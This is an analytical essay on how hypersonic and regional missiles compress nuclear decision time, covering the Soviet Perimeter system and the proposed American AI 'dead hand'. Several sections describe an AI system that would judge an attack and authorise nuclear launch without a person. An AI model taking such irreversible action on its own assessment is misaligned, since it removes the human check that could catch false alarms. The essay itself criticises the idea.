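Eight conventional missiles could not destroy Russia's silos, so the danger would be to its leaders. They would have to send the launch order before the missiles landed, but crews could carry it out afterwards, so the calculation can leave out the time needed for launching. Russia does not publish how long its procedures take, so the calculation has to use American figures instead.

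| Minutes | Dark Eagle | Ballistic, usual arc | Ballistic, depressed trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Detection | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Assessment | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Transmission | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Left for the leaders | 3 | 5 | 1 |

A glider launched from Germany would reach Moscow 20 minutes sooner than a missile with a 30-minute flight from the United States. Basing the missile in Germany accounts for 18 of those minutes, and making it a glider accounts for the other two. A glider can also reduce warning time by staying below the radar horizon, but that would matter less on this route than over the Arctic, because Russia has a large early-warning radar in Kaliningrad, almost directly under the flight path, and a glider would come into its view soon after launch.

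This is a better case for AI than anything at intercontinental range. Software that assessed the attack instantly would give the leaders six minutes instead of three. But in the American timetable, it takes six minutes just to reach and brief the president. If the Russian system is no quicker, reaching and briefing Russia's president would use all six minutes and leave no time to think.

### Nuclear or conventional

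Oreshnik, Kinzhal and Zircon can all carry nuclear or conventional warheads. The target country cannot tell from satellite or radar tracking which kind is on board, and finds out only when the missile lands. Faster software would not help, because the sensors do not collect the information it would need. A classifier's output would at best be a guess based on circumstances such as the number of missiles and their apparent targets.

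Better evidence is available before the launch. According to the footnotes to *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, Russia is believed to store its shorter-range nuclear warheads away from their launchers, although troops could move them to the launch units at short notice. An analyst would therefore learn more from an unusual convoy leaving a storage site than from any radar track. AI that searched satellite pictures for such movements would have hours or days to do so. The distance between warheads and launchers may be shrinking, however. Kristensen and colleagues report that a nuclear storage site in Belarus appears to be nearly finished.

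The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how dangerous the ambiguity is. Russia has fired Kinzhals, Iskanders and several types of nuclear-capable cruise missile at the country for years. Rannou (2026), in *Russian attacks kill 12, injure 82 across Ukraine over past day*, reported that Russia launched 84 cruise missiles and an undisclosed number of Zircons and ballistic missiles on the night of 20 November 2026. No government is known to have mistaken any of these attacks for a nuclear one. This is only partly reassuring. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to fire back, and everyone expected conventional strikes because they had been happening nightly. A nuclear-armed alliance would have no such history to go on when the first of these missiles crossed into its territory.

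### How Russia announced its Oreshnik strikes

Russia's behaviour suggests that it takes the danger of a mistake seriously, at least where the United States is concerned. The first Oreshnik strike hit a missile factory in Dnipro on 21 November 2024. The missile released several warheads, an arrangement normally found on nuclear missiles, but they were empty, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. The Kremlin said it had sent Washington an automatic notice 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving brief advance notice. Russia did not have to send one, because its launch-notification agreement with the United States covers only intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. Putin described the weapon in a televised speech later that day.

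The second strike hit the Lviv region, near Poland, on the night of 8–9 January 2026. Moscow announced that it had used an Oreshnik but did not say where, according to Daily Sabah's *Russia uses new Oreshnik missile in overnight Ukraine strike*. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Moscow called the attack retaliation for a drone strike on one of Putin's residences, which Ukraine and President Trump both said had not happened.

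On 24 May 2026, Russia hit Bila Tserkva, south of Kyiv, with an Oreshnik missile. The defence ministry confirmed the strike and cited Ukrainian "terrorist attacks", according to Newswav's *Russia deploys Oreshnik missile as revenge attack on Ukraine*. A second Oreshnik launched that night apparently came down in Russian-occupied territory, according to a monitoring channel quoted by Euromaidan Press. There were still only three confirmed strikes in September, when Mukhina (2026) reported in *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* that a Russian lawmaker had threatened a fourth.

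It is unclear whether Russia notified Washington before either 2026 strike. But President Volodymyr Zelensky warned of the May attack the day before, citing Ukrainian, European and American intelligence, The Kyiv Independent reported. Rumours of the first strike had also circulated on Ukrainian Telegram channels about a day ahead. Pre-launch intelligence gave far more time than any improvement in assessing the missile in flight could have.

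### Moscow's fear and Washington's answer

Putin objected to the German plan within weeks of its announcement. In a speech in July 2024, he said the American missiles could reach important Russian government and military sites in about ten minutes and might carry nuclear warheads in the future. That flight time is about right for Dark Eagle.

The United States answered that the missiles were conventional and were there to deter Russia. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, had already explained the reasoning to Congress that March, in testimony quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Hypersonic Nuclear Weapon Is Already On its Way*. He said other countries would be much less likely to mistake an American hypersonic launch for a nuclear attack "because we are not developing nuclear-armed hypersonics". He argued that Russian and Chinese missiles were more dangerous because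 they could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

This addresses only half of Moscow's worry. A conventional warhead that hits the right building kills the people inside as surely as a nuclear one, and a leader who expects to be killed by either has a reason to order retaliation early. But eight missiles could not reliably kill everyone with the authority to order a Russian nuclear strike, let alone destroy the forces that would carry it out. Moscow's fear would be more justified if the United States stationed several batteries in Europe and had good intelligence on where Russia's leaders were.

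For now the flight from Germany is hypothetical. *Intermediate-Range Missile Deployment in Doubt* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth decided in May 2026 not to send the battalion, and links the decision to a quarrel between Trump and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, over the war with Iran. Press reports also mentioned American fears of Russian escalation. In July the United States agreed that Germany could buy and station Tomahawk cruise missiles instead, according to Janes (2026). Tomahawks are subsonic and would take hours rather than minutes to fly as far as Moscow. But Janes also reports that Germany and its partners are developing their own hypersonic gliders.

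### American interest in a nuclear glider

Horowitz's reassurance may not hold for long. The Congressional Research Service still wrote in May 2026 that the United States was not known to be developing gliders for nuclear warheads, but the Arms Control Association's article cites budget documents as evidence that it is moving toward doing so.

The Navy and Air Force want about $280 million in fiscal year 2027 for research on future nuclear re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads on the way down. The Air Force documents mention boost-glide designs, and the Navy plans to test a prototype warhead fuze on a hypersonic glide vehicle in 2028. The agency that builds American warheads has also been studying "various non-ballistic reentry vehicles" for a possible new warhead called WXX. In April 2026, a congressman asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon should be thinking about a future sea-launched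 nuclear weapon, possibly a hypersonic one, and Hegseth replied, "Yes, they are."

None of this is a decision to build a weapon. The budget pays for studies and test flights, and Hegseth was answering a question about what the Pentagon should be thinking about. But the work follows a 25-year plan that dates from the Biden administration, so the interest did not begin with Hegseth. Its purpose is to get warheads past future Russian and Chinese missile defences, not to reach targets sooner. Russia gives the same motive for Avangard. If the United States fields nuclear gliders, Russia and China will no longer be able to assume that an American glider is conventional, and the ambiguity Horowitz complained of will affect both sides.

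### Submarines have been this close for decades

An American submarine in the Norwegian Sea, about 2,100 km from Moscow, could hit the city with a ballistic missile in about 12 minutes, or in about eight on a depressed trajectory. A Russian submarine 1,000 km off the American coast could hit a coastal city in about eight minutes. These missiles carry nuclear warheads, and both countries have faced such threats since the 1960s. If a ten-minute flight made AI necessary in nuclear command, it would have been necessary since then.

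This objection shows that such short flights are not new, but it is weaker support for the claim that regional missiles add nothing to the danger. A submarine near an enemy coast risks being found and sunk, so it is likely to go there only in a serious crisis, whereas a battery in Germany or Belarus can stay within range for years. A government might also fire a conventional Dark Eagle or Oreshnik during a war in which it would never fire a nuclear missile from a submarine. Russia has already used Oreshnik this way. The other side would then have to judge an ambiguous launch during a battle, perhaps with some of its sensors already damaged.

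Those are good reasons to worry about where countries put regional missiles and what warheads those missiles carry, but the reasons apply to ballistic missiles nearly as much as to gliders. In the 1980s the Soviet Union faced the same short flight times from submarine-launched missiles and from US Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany. It prepared for the possibility that its leaders would be dead before they could decide how to respond.

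## Perimeter: how the Soviet Union partly automated retaliation

Perimeter is the closest thing to a historical test of whether short flight times lead a country to automate nuclear command. The Soviet Union built it to order retaliation after its leaders had been killed. The system used sensors and fixed rules rather than machine learning.

### Pershing II

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a missile that could hit targets throughout Western Europe. NATO responded in 1979 by deciding to station new American missiles there, including the Pershing II, an accurate ballistic missile with a mobile launcher. The first Pershing IIs reached West Germany in late 1983. David Hoffman, author of the history *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that during these years Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could order a response.

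The two governments disagreed about whether the missile could reach Moscow from its bases in south-western Germany, roughly 2,000 km away. The United States gave the missile's range as about 1,800 km, while Soviet officials put it at about 2,500 km. Even the American figure was not entirely reassuring, because crews could move the launchers, and the north-eastern corner of West Germany was only about 1,700 km from Moscow. NATO had good reasons not to put nuclear missiles beside the East German border, but Soviet planners could not be sure that it never would.

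A missile fired from south-western Germany would have taken about 12 minutes to reach Moscow, as would a ballistic missile fired from Wiesbaden today. By American timings, that would have left five minutes for a decision, which several Soviet leaders had to agree on.

Soviet commanders gave different accounts of how tense the early 1980s were. General Viktor Yesin, who was responsible for medium-range missiles on the rocket forces' operations staff in 1983, described the period as a peak of tension in an interview for Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse*. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who was deputy head of the General Staff at the time, said that nobody there had considered war imminent, in an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection prepared for the Pentagon. He was rebutting a KGB defector, so he had a motive to make the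 General Staff sound calm.

Pershing II cannot have been the original reason for Perimeter, because the defence ministry ordered work on the system's command rockets in 1974 and test flights began in 1979, four years before the first Pershing II arrived. Perimeter entered service in January 1985. Fear of the new missiles may have kept the project going or raised its priority.

An older reason was that the Soviet Union had little usable warning even of ordinary intercontinental missiles. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that it had no radars far forward of its territory, like the American ones in Greenland, and that adding satellites later would not have gained its leaders much time. They also could not rely on two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), which Podvig runs. In the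 late 1960s a government commission considered launch on warning, but the Soviet Union chose instead to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. This plan needed hardened silos and a way to get an order to them after Moscow had been hit.

### From the alarm to the launch order

Podvig uses the name Perimeter only for the rockets that carry launch orders, and "Dead Hand" for an arrangement in which a backup command post would fire automatically. Most writers use both names for the whole system. Podvig's description and that of Valery Yarynich, a former rocket forces colonel who worked on it, suggest this sequence:

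1. An alarm reaches the General Staff, and the duty officer sets up a secure conference call. It probably has to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
2. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command" from their nuclear briefcases. In peacetime the launch equipment is physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command enables it. It also gives a backup command post conditional authority to order a launch.
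3. Sensors measure light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
4. If they register an explosion, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If the links work and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, since somebody with authority is presumably still alive.
5. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to a duty crew in a protected bunker.
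6. The crew launches command rockets, which fly over the missile fields and transmit the launch order by radio directly to the silos and mobile launchers.

The last step has the best outside evidence. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missile launches 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the exercise behind them from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed important details. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent an activation message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes for unlocking the missiles. The station then transmitted a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18 intercontinental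 missile, which then flew from its silo to a test area in Kamchatka.

Blair wrote that the real rockets would transmit for about 30 minutes and that missiles could fire without any action by their local crews. The United States had also built radio rockets for a similar purpose.

### Did people remain in the chain?

Former Soviet officials gave conflicting accounts in the early 1990s of who, or what, would make the decision in the bunker.

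| Official | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff, rocket forces | A system existed that sensors would trigger automatically, once switched on in a crisis |
| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser on strategy to the chief of the General Staff | The General Staff considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous |
| Vitaly Katayev | Adviser on defence industry, Communist Party Central Committee | The system was working by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic |
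| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute | Surikov's team designed an automatic trigger, but the military never adopted it |

In the most specific account, recorded by Hines and colleagues, Surikov said his team designed the seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or cut off. He said the head of his institute and the party secretary for military industry approved the design, but Akhromeyev rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the same general who had told Hines that the automatic system existed. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized". Hines wrote up the interview from notes. According to the collection, its records vary in detail and many of the Soviet officials were uncomfortable with the questions.

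Soviet documents also support this account. Podvig reports that officials in the 1980s discussed letting leaders switch on an automatic mode in a threatening period and warn the adversary that they had done so. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated in that mode. Hoffman also describes a bunker in which three duty officers would have decided whether to launch.

The evidence therefore supports a system that automated the delivery of the order but left the decision to launch with people. It is less clear how much discretion they had. Podvig says the crew's degree of freedom is unknown, and in Blair's account a small team was there only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". A crew with orders to launch whenever the sensors and links met the conditions would have had little to decide. Specialists consulted by the New York Times at the time thought Blair's theory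 unlikely but by no means impossible, The Independent reported.

### A reason to wait

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, another Russian familiar with the system, argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes their explanation from a 2009 article in Wired. Zheleznyakov said Perimeter's purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". A leader who believes that retaliation will be impossible after the first explosion must either launch on an uncertain warning or risk never launching. If retaliation is guaranteed, the leader can wait to see whether anything explodes.

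With a 12-minute flight and three minutes for transmission, leaders would have to give a launch order by minute 9 for it to go out before impact. Under the Soviet procedure, they could send the preliminary command by then and postpone the launch decision. If the alarm was false, as in September 1983, no explosions would follow and nobody would need to launch. Perimeter moved the deadline past the first explosion, whereas using AI to speed up assessment gives leaders a few more minutes before the deadline.

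It could do this only because Soviet plans did not require most of the missiles to survive. One Soviet document cited by Podvig estimated that about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. But Surikov told Hines that knowledgeable Soviet leaders preferred to strike first in a crisis because they doubted that their missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively. Akhromeyev disagreed, saying that a decision would have taken so long that the Soviet Union could only have responded to an attack. If Surikov was right about his superiors, Perimeter may have reassured them less than its designers hoped.

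The procedure also left some time pressure, because leaders still had to send the preliminary command before they were killed. Sending it early in a crisis was the surest way to do this, but it would have lengthened the period in which a mistake by the sensors or the crew could have led to a launch.

A RAND study treats a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war. The conditions offer some protection, since an earthquake produces no flash or radiation and a broken cable produces no explosion. But a single nuclear explosion near Moscow, even an accidental one, could set off the sensors and cut the links to the General Staff at the same moment. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have presumed one explosion accidental and chosen not to retaliate. A crew cut off in a bunker would have found that judgement much harder to make. Blair thought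 the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis.

Secrecy weakened the system in another way, because an American planner who did not know about Perimeter could still believe that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when a Wired writer described the system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, he replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Secrecy did not affect the argument about restraint, since only the leaders in Moscow had to trust the system for it to calm them. But that argument comes mainly from people who knew about Perimeter or built it, and no real attack has tested it.

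The American response to the same problem suggests that short flight times need not lead to automation. Soviet submarines could strike Washington as quickly as a Pershing II could have struck Moscow. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. While the Soviet Union relied more on machinery, the United States gave conditional authority to more people, which brought its own risk of an unauthorised launch.

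### Perimeter today

Russian officials say little about the system, but General Sergei Karakayev, commander of the rocket forces, confirmed in 2011 that it was operational. ABC News had reported in 2009 that it was on a lower level of alert than during the Cold War. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that in November 2020 Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be ...". The newspaper brought up Perimeter in that context, but Putin did not mention it in the remarks it reported.

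Yesin, by then retired, said in 2018 that Perimeter might become ineffective if the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. That treaty had eliminated Pershing II and banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, which would have included Dark Eagle. The United States left in 2019. Yesin's warning shows that missiles based close to Russia, hypersonic or not, still worry Russian specialists.

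Russia's published nuclear doctrine has moved closer to launch on warning. Since 2020 it has listed reliable data on an incoming ballistic missile attack as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons, and a 2024 revision added mass launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks that Russia may have chosen this wording to keep attackers uncertain, and that its basic procedures have probably changed little.

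In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, invoked the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Trump, who announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. Medvedev was using the system's reputation as a threat, which its builders could not do while it was secret.

### Automation as a threat

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether automation makes such threats more effective. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who defended American hypersonic missiles before Congress. The theory comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who hands a nuclear launch to a computer does something similar, because the computer will carry out the threat regardless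 of the consequences unless someone programs it to take them into account.

Respondents read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against the invading forces. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected NATO's attack. Western intelligence had confirmed that this system was on.

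In the first experiment, 800 members of the British public each read one of the two versions. The second, with about 1,060 people, left out the sentences saying whether Putin or a computer would have the final say. The third used this milder wording with 117 members of parliament, who each read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
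|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | +12.3 points | Higher | +0.6 points, not significant |
| Support for defying it | Lower | Lower, not significant | −9 points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | +13 points | Higher | +1.6 points, not significant |

In the first experiment, the share of participants strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9 percent to 20 percent when the threat was automated. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or for keeping British nuclear weapons, so the expected drawbacks for Russia did not appear.

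Oddly, members of parliament were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they thought Russia about equally likely to carry out either one, at roughly 39 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters. The difference of nine percentage points amounts to only about ten of the 117 politicians, so the finding needs repeating with a larger group.

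An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also reports how the politicians reacted to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale of opposition to defying Putin, an explicit nuclear threat under human control raised average opposition by 0.39 points compared with the vague warning. Automating the threat added another 0.18 points. Most of the effect on that scale therefore came from making the nuclear threat explicit, which requires no new technology.

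The experiment also favored automation by telling respondents that the system was definitely on. A real government would have to convince its opponent of this without revealing how to disable the system, and the opponent might still suspect a hidden override. Soviet officials considered announcing an automatic mode to deter a strike on their leaders, but they decided against having one, even in the decade when they most feared a sudden attack.

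In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter as fundamentally defensive but warn that a state could use an automated system to protect a conquest. They do not recommend that any country build one. In their Estonian scenario, no missile is heading for Moscow and Putin has plenty of time to decide. A government could want automation for this purpose even if hypersonic missiles did not exist, and still publicly cite them as its reason.

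## The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In August 2019 two American specialists proposed an automated system for the United States and named it after the Soviet one. Adam Lowther taught courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force, and Curtis McGiffin was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, made what is still the best-known case that faster missiles require AI in nuclear command. It runs roughly like this:

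1. New Russian and Chinese weapons are shortening the time American leaders have to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct their forces.
2. The nuclear command system is too slow for the time that will remain, and the planned modernisation will not fix this.
3. Every other remedy has serious drawbacks.
4. An AI system with responses chosen in advance could act fast enough.
5. The United States may therefore need to build one.

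The word "may" is theirs, and they end by saying that the choice of remedy is "not our primary concern". After weeks of mostly hostile comment, Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man, saying that the original title was meant to be provocative and that AI was only one of four options. The complaint is partly fair, but the sequel five years later concluded that America needed a dead hand "more than ever".

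### The weapons and the minutes

Avangard is the only hypersonic weapon that Lowther and McGiffin name. They list it with two Russian cruise missiles, the Kaliber-M and the Kh-102, and with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. They also warn about stealthy cruise missiles in general, including those fired from a launcher disguised as a shipping container.

Most of these weapons are slow. The Kh-102 flies below the speed of sound, and Poseidon would need many hours to cross an ocean. They threaten early warning because sensors may detect them late or not at all. Software cannot assess an attack that no sensor has detected, so a faster decision system would do little against these weapons. O'Brien (2019) adds in *Whither Skynet?* that Poseidon could hardly reach an air base in Nebraska, and that Washington has been exposed to submarine-launched cruise missiles for decades.

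Lowther and McGiffin give flight times of about 30 minutes for a land-based missile and 15 minutes for a submarine-launched one. For a hypersonic cruise missile, they quote a RAND engineer's figure of six minutes. At Mach 5, the speed they mention, a missile covers only about 540 km in that time. A ballistic missile would cover the same distance about as quickly, so the short flight time comes mostly from launching close to the target.

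O'Brien overstates the case in the other direction, writing that gliders give leaders more warning because they are slower than ballistic missiles on long flights. Tracy and Wright calculate that, between Russia and the United States, this is true only if the ballistic missile flies a depressed trajectory. O'Brien's claim that the president would still know roughly how many weapons were coming is better supported.

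Suppose an AI system could assess the attack and choose a response instantly. Using Blair's estimates for the remaining steps, the time to spare would be:

| Minutes | Land-based missile | Submarine missile | Hypersonic cruise missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Detection | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Transmission | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Launch | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| Time to spare | 19 | 4 | −5 |

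People already have time to decide how to respond to the land-based missile, though not much. The machine would be too late against the six-minute missile, and would still be two minutes short even if it transmitted the order instantly. It would make the clearest difference against the submarine missile, which is not a new threat.

In six minutes, a hypersonic cruise missile fired from a ship could reach Washington but not the American silos, which are much more than 540 km from the sea. The silo missiles would survive such a strike, but it would be difficult to find somebody alive with the authority to launch them. Perimeter dealt with that problem without launching anything before the first explosion.

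### The other remedies

Lowther and McGiffin consider, as one alternative, a force that could absorb a surprise attack, for instance by moving land-based missiles out of silos and onto roads and railways. They concede that this might deter an attacker, but object that it means accepting many American deaths, perhaps the loss of the country's leaders, and damage to the arsenal and its communications. It would also upend a modernisation plan then expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

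They also consider pre-emption, which would combine better intelligence on enemy preparations with a policy of striking first when an attack looked imminent. They call this "antithetical to American values" but possibly better than the destruction of American society. Their remaining alternative is to station missiles near Russia or China, so that leaders there lose as much warning time as American leaders have and agree to negotiate. They credit such deployments with producing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but say the approach would fail if a power such as China refused to take part. It might also revive the fear of decapitation that helped sustain Perimeter.

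The objection about American deaths is weak. Launching on warning does not stop the missiles already on their way, so those Americans would die in either case. An early launch would save the silo missiles and might destroy some Russian missiles that had not yet been fired. The United States also has submarines that can already survive a first strike, but Lowther and McGiffin leave them out of their discussion of this option.

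Two weeks after the article appeared, Michael Horowitz, then a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a country with secure second-strike forces "can probably absorb some of these variations in speed" (Field 2019, *Strangelove redux*). Field also reports Lowther and McGiffin's answer that a second strike means there has already been a first one.

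By Lowther and McGiffin's own account, an attacker is deterred by the belief that retaliation is guaranteed. Retaliation does not have to be fast for an attacker to believe this. A submarine could respond the next day, provided the order got through.

The stronger argument for their proposal is that a launch order might not get through. Lowther worried that the peacetime communications network and the stripped-down wartime one might both fail before leaders had evaluated the attack and sent an order. A machine could avoid this problem by firing before the networks failed. O'Brien suggests less drastic ways to keep command working: mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and a "letter of last resort", a sealed order that tells a submarine captain what to do if the government has been destroyed. The letter is risky because a captain out of contact could wrongly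 conclude that the government was gone. Still, none of these measures requires launching on a warning that might be false.

### What the system would do

In the 2019 version, the president decides in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. AI then detects an attack, picks the matching response and directs the forces to carry it out. Lowther describes this as a change from "detect-decide-direct" to "decide-detect-direct".

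The name "dead hand" is misleading because the American system would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat", whereas Perimeter had to wait for a nuclear explosion. The proposal would therefore automate launching on warning, which Perimeter gave Soviet leaders a reason not to do.

Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged the limits of the technology. The program that mastered the board game Go learned by playing repeatedly, but AI can't practice nuclear war that way. They thought AI might ease the time pressure only "to a small degree", and wrote that its failures were "numerous".

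*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) described the design in more detail. Soon after an election, the new president would go through possible enemy first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the option closest to the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary. Soviet officials considered doing much the same in the 1980s but dropped the idea.

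They oppose using a general AI and say their approach doesn't give AI the authority to make decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the automatic mode, in which the president would have chosen the responses in advance, but the system would decide whether an attack was happening and which of the imagined attacks it most resembled. If nobody had imagined the actual attack, the system would still use the response planned for the most similar one.

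The peacetime rehearsal is the most persuasive part of the plan. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a real attack would be "on-the-job training at its worst". A president who had already thought through the main cases would make better use of the few minutes available, but this rehearsal would work just as well without AI, using paper and a conference table.

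### Thin data and false alarms

Horowitz told Field that an early-warning algorithm would have to rely entirely on simulated data, because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. Lowther and McGiffin answered in 2024 that existing sensors collect abundant data for training algorithms on narrow tasks, such as recognising a missile's infrared signature. Both are right, because they are describing different tasks. Developers can use data from real test flights and space launches to train a classifier to recognise rocket exhaust, but they have no real data on what the start of a nuclear war looks like.

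To guard against mistakes, the 2024 design would also have several differently built algorithms examine the same data, and a person would step in if they disagreed. If three algorithms each misread one harmless event in a hundred, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would misread only one in a million. But the mistakes would often be related, because the algorithms would share training data and sensors.

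*Bad Idea*, a reply from the Washington research institute CSIS, recounts a false alarm in November 1979, when somebody inadvertently fed a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the American warning system. Three algorithms might well have agreed that it was an attack, since the data described one. Officers found the mistake by checking a separate warning system. Lowther and McGiffin cite the rule that satellites and radars must agree as a model of redundancy, but on Blair's timetable the radar reports arrive only between minutes 10 and 15. An automatic system would lose much of its speed if it waited for them, and would be exposed to the kind of error that occurred in 1979 if it did not.

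In September 1983 a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five. A system built to find the closest scenario would have looked up the response to a five-missile attack. Programmers could make it treat small attacks as likely false alarms, but then it might not respond to a real one.

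Keeping a person in charge does not remove the problem. Horowitz worried that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment", or that there would be no Petrov. Field describes an experiment with pilots who had said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In the simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they reported supporting evidence that had not existed.

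Lowther replied that critics expect AI to be perfect but do not hold people to that standard. People make mistakes because of stress, groupthink and bias, and he thinks layers of checks have kept those mistakes from causing nuclear miscalculations. An AI system, he said, would need such checks too. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a flawless machine, but the automatic mode removes one of the checks, a person who can decide that the warning on the screen is wrong.

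Lowther also predicted that AI would overcome its 2019 limitations, and it has overcome many of them. CSIS pointed to self-driving cars confused by jaywalkers and to a face-recognition program that matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots, but those examples are little guide to AI in 2026. O'Brien's objection holds up better. In Go, the positions of all the pieces are always visible, but an enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war and attack the sensors and their communications once it began. Even a better program could not recover the data a destroyed satellite would have collected.

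Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, thought the United States needed to respond to its rivals' use of AI, but not with a dead hand. They identified 99 parts of the American system from public sources and, after interviewing specialists, judged that about 39 percent could plausibly use deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. These included radio terminals and other communications equipment. They worried about errors building up as one learning system passed its output to the next. In a chain of ten systems, each wrong 1 percent of the time independently of the others, at least one would err in nearly 10 percent of cases.

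### "No. We do not."

The clearest official reaction came from Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office for spreading AI through the armed forces. Klare (2023), in *Assessing the Dangers*, recalls asking him at a Georgetown University conference in September 2019 whether he had any doubts about AI in nuclear command. Shanahan said that nobody supported military AI more strongly than he did, "but there is one area where I pause", which was nuclear command.

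He had also read the article. "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" he said, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). He called nuclear command and control "the ultimate human decision" and said the technology was still immature.

Shanahan's opinion carried weight because his job was to promote AI. But his centre had no part in modernising nuclear command, so his opinion was not a policy ruling, and an objection based on immature technology would weaken as the technology improved. By 2025, when he had retired, his position no longer depended on that argument. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects AI to match or exceed people at more and more national security work, but still wants humans to make the launch decision. He thinks automated launch is relatively easy to prohibit, and is more concerned that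 AI in ordinary intelligence and planning systems will shape what leaders believe about a crisis without their knowing it.

Air University, the Air Force's centre for military education, republished the 2019 article on its website, but that does not amount to an endorsement. Reiner and Wehsener took the article as a sign of an intense debate inside the government. Their evidence was that senior officers wanted AI specialists for the modernisation programme, which does not show that anyone in office was arguing for automatic launch.

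### A new reason for the same system

In their 2024 sequel, Lowther and McGiffin began instead with China's growing arsenal, North Korea's expansion of its forces, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine and suspension of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. They still wrote of compressed time, but blamed it on unspecified new types of weapons and on "the sheer number of capabilities" that adversaries were fielding. They did not mention hypersonic missiles.

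Larger arsenals do not make missiles arrive sooner, though they may be a reason to worry about American deterrence. The articles' figures do not show decision time shrinking either. The president had "at most, six minutes" to decide in the 2019 article and "less than 10 minutes" in the 2024 article, which are probably two different estimates of much the same thing. The proposed remedy stayed the same even after hypersonic missiles, which had supposedly made it necessary, dropped out of the argument. This suggests that they were never essential to the argument.

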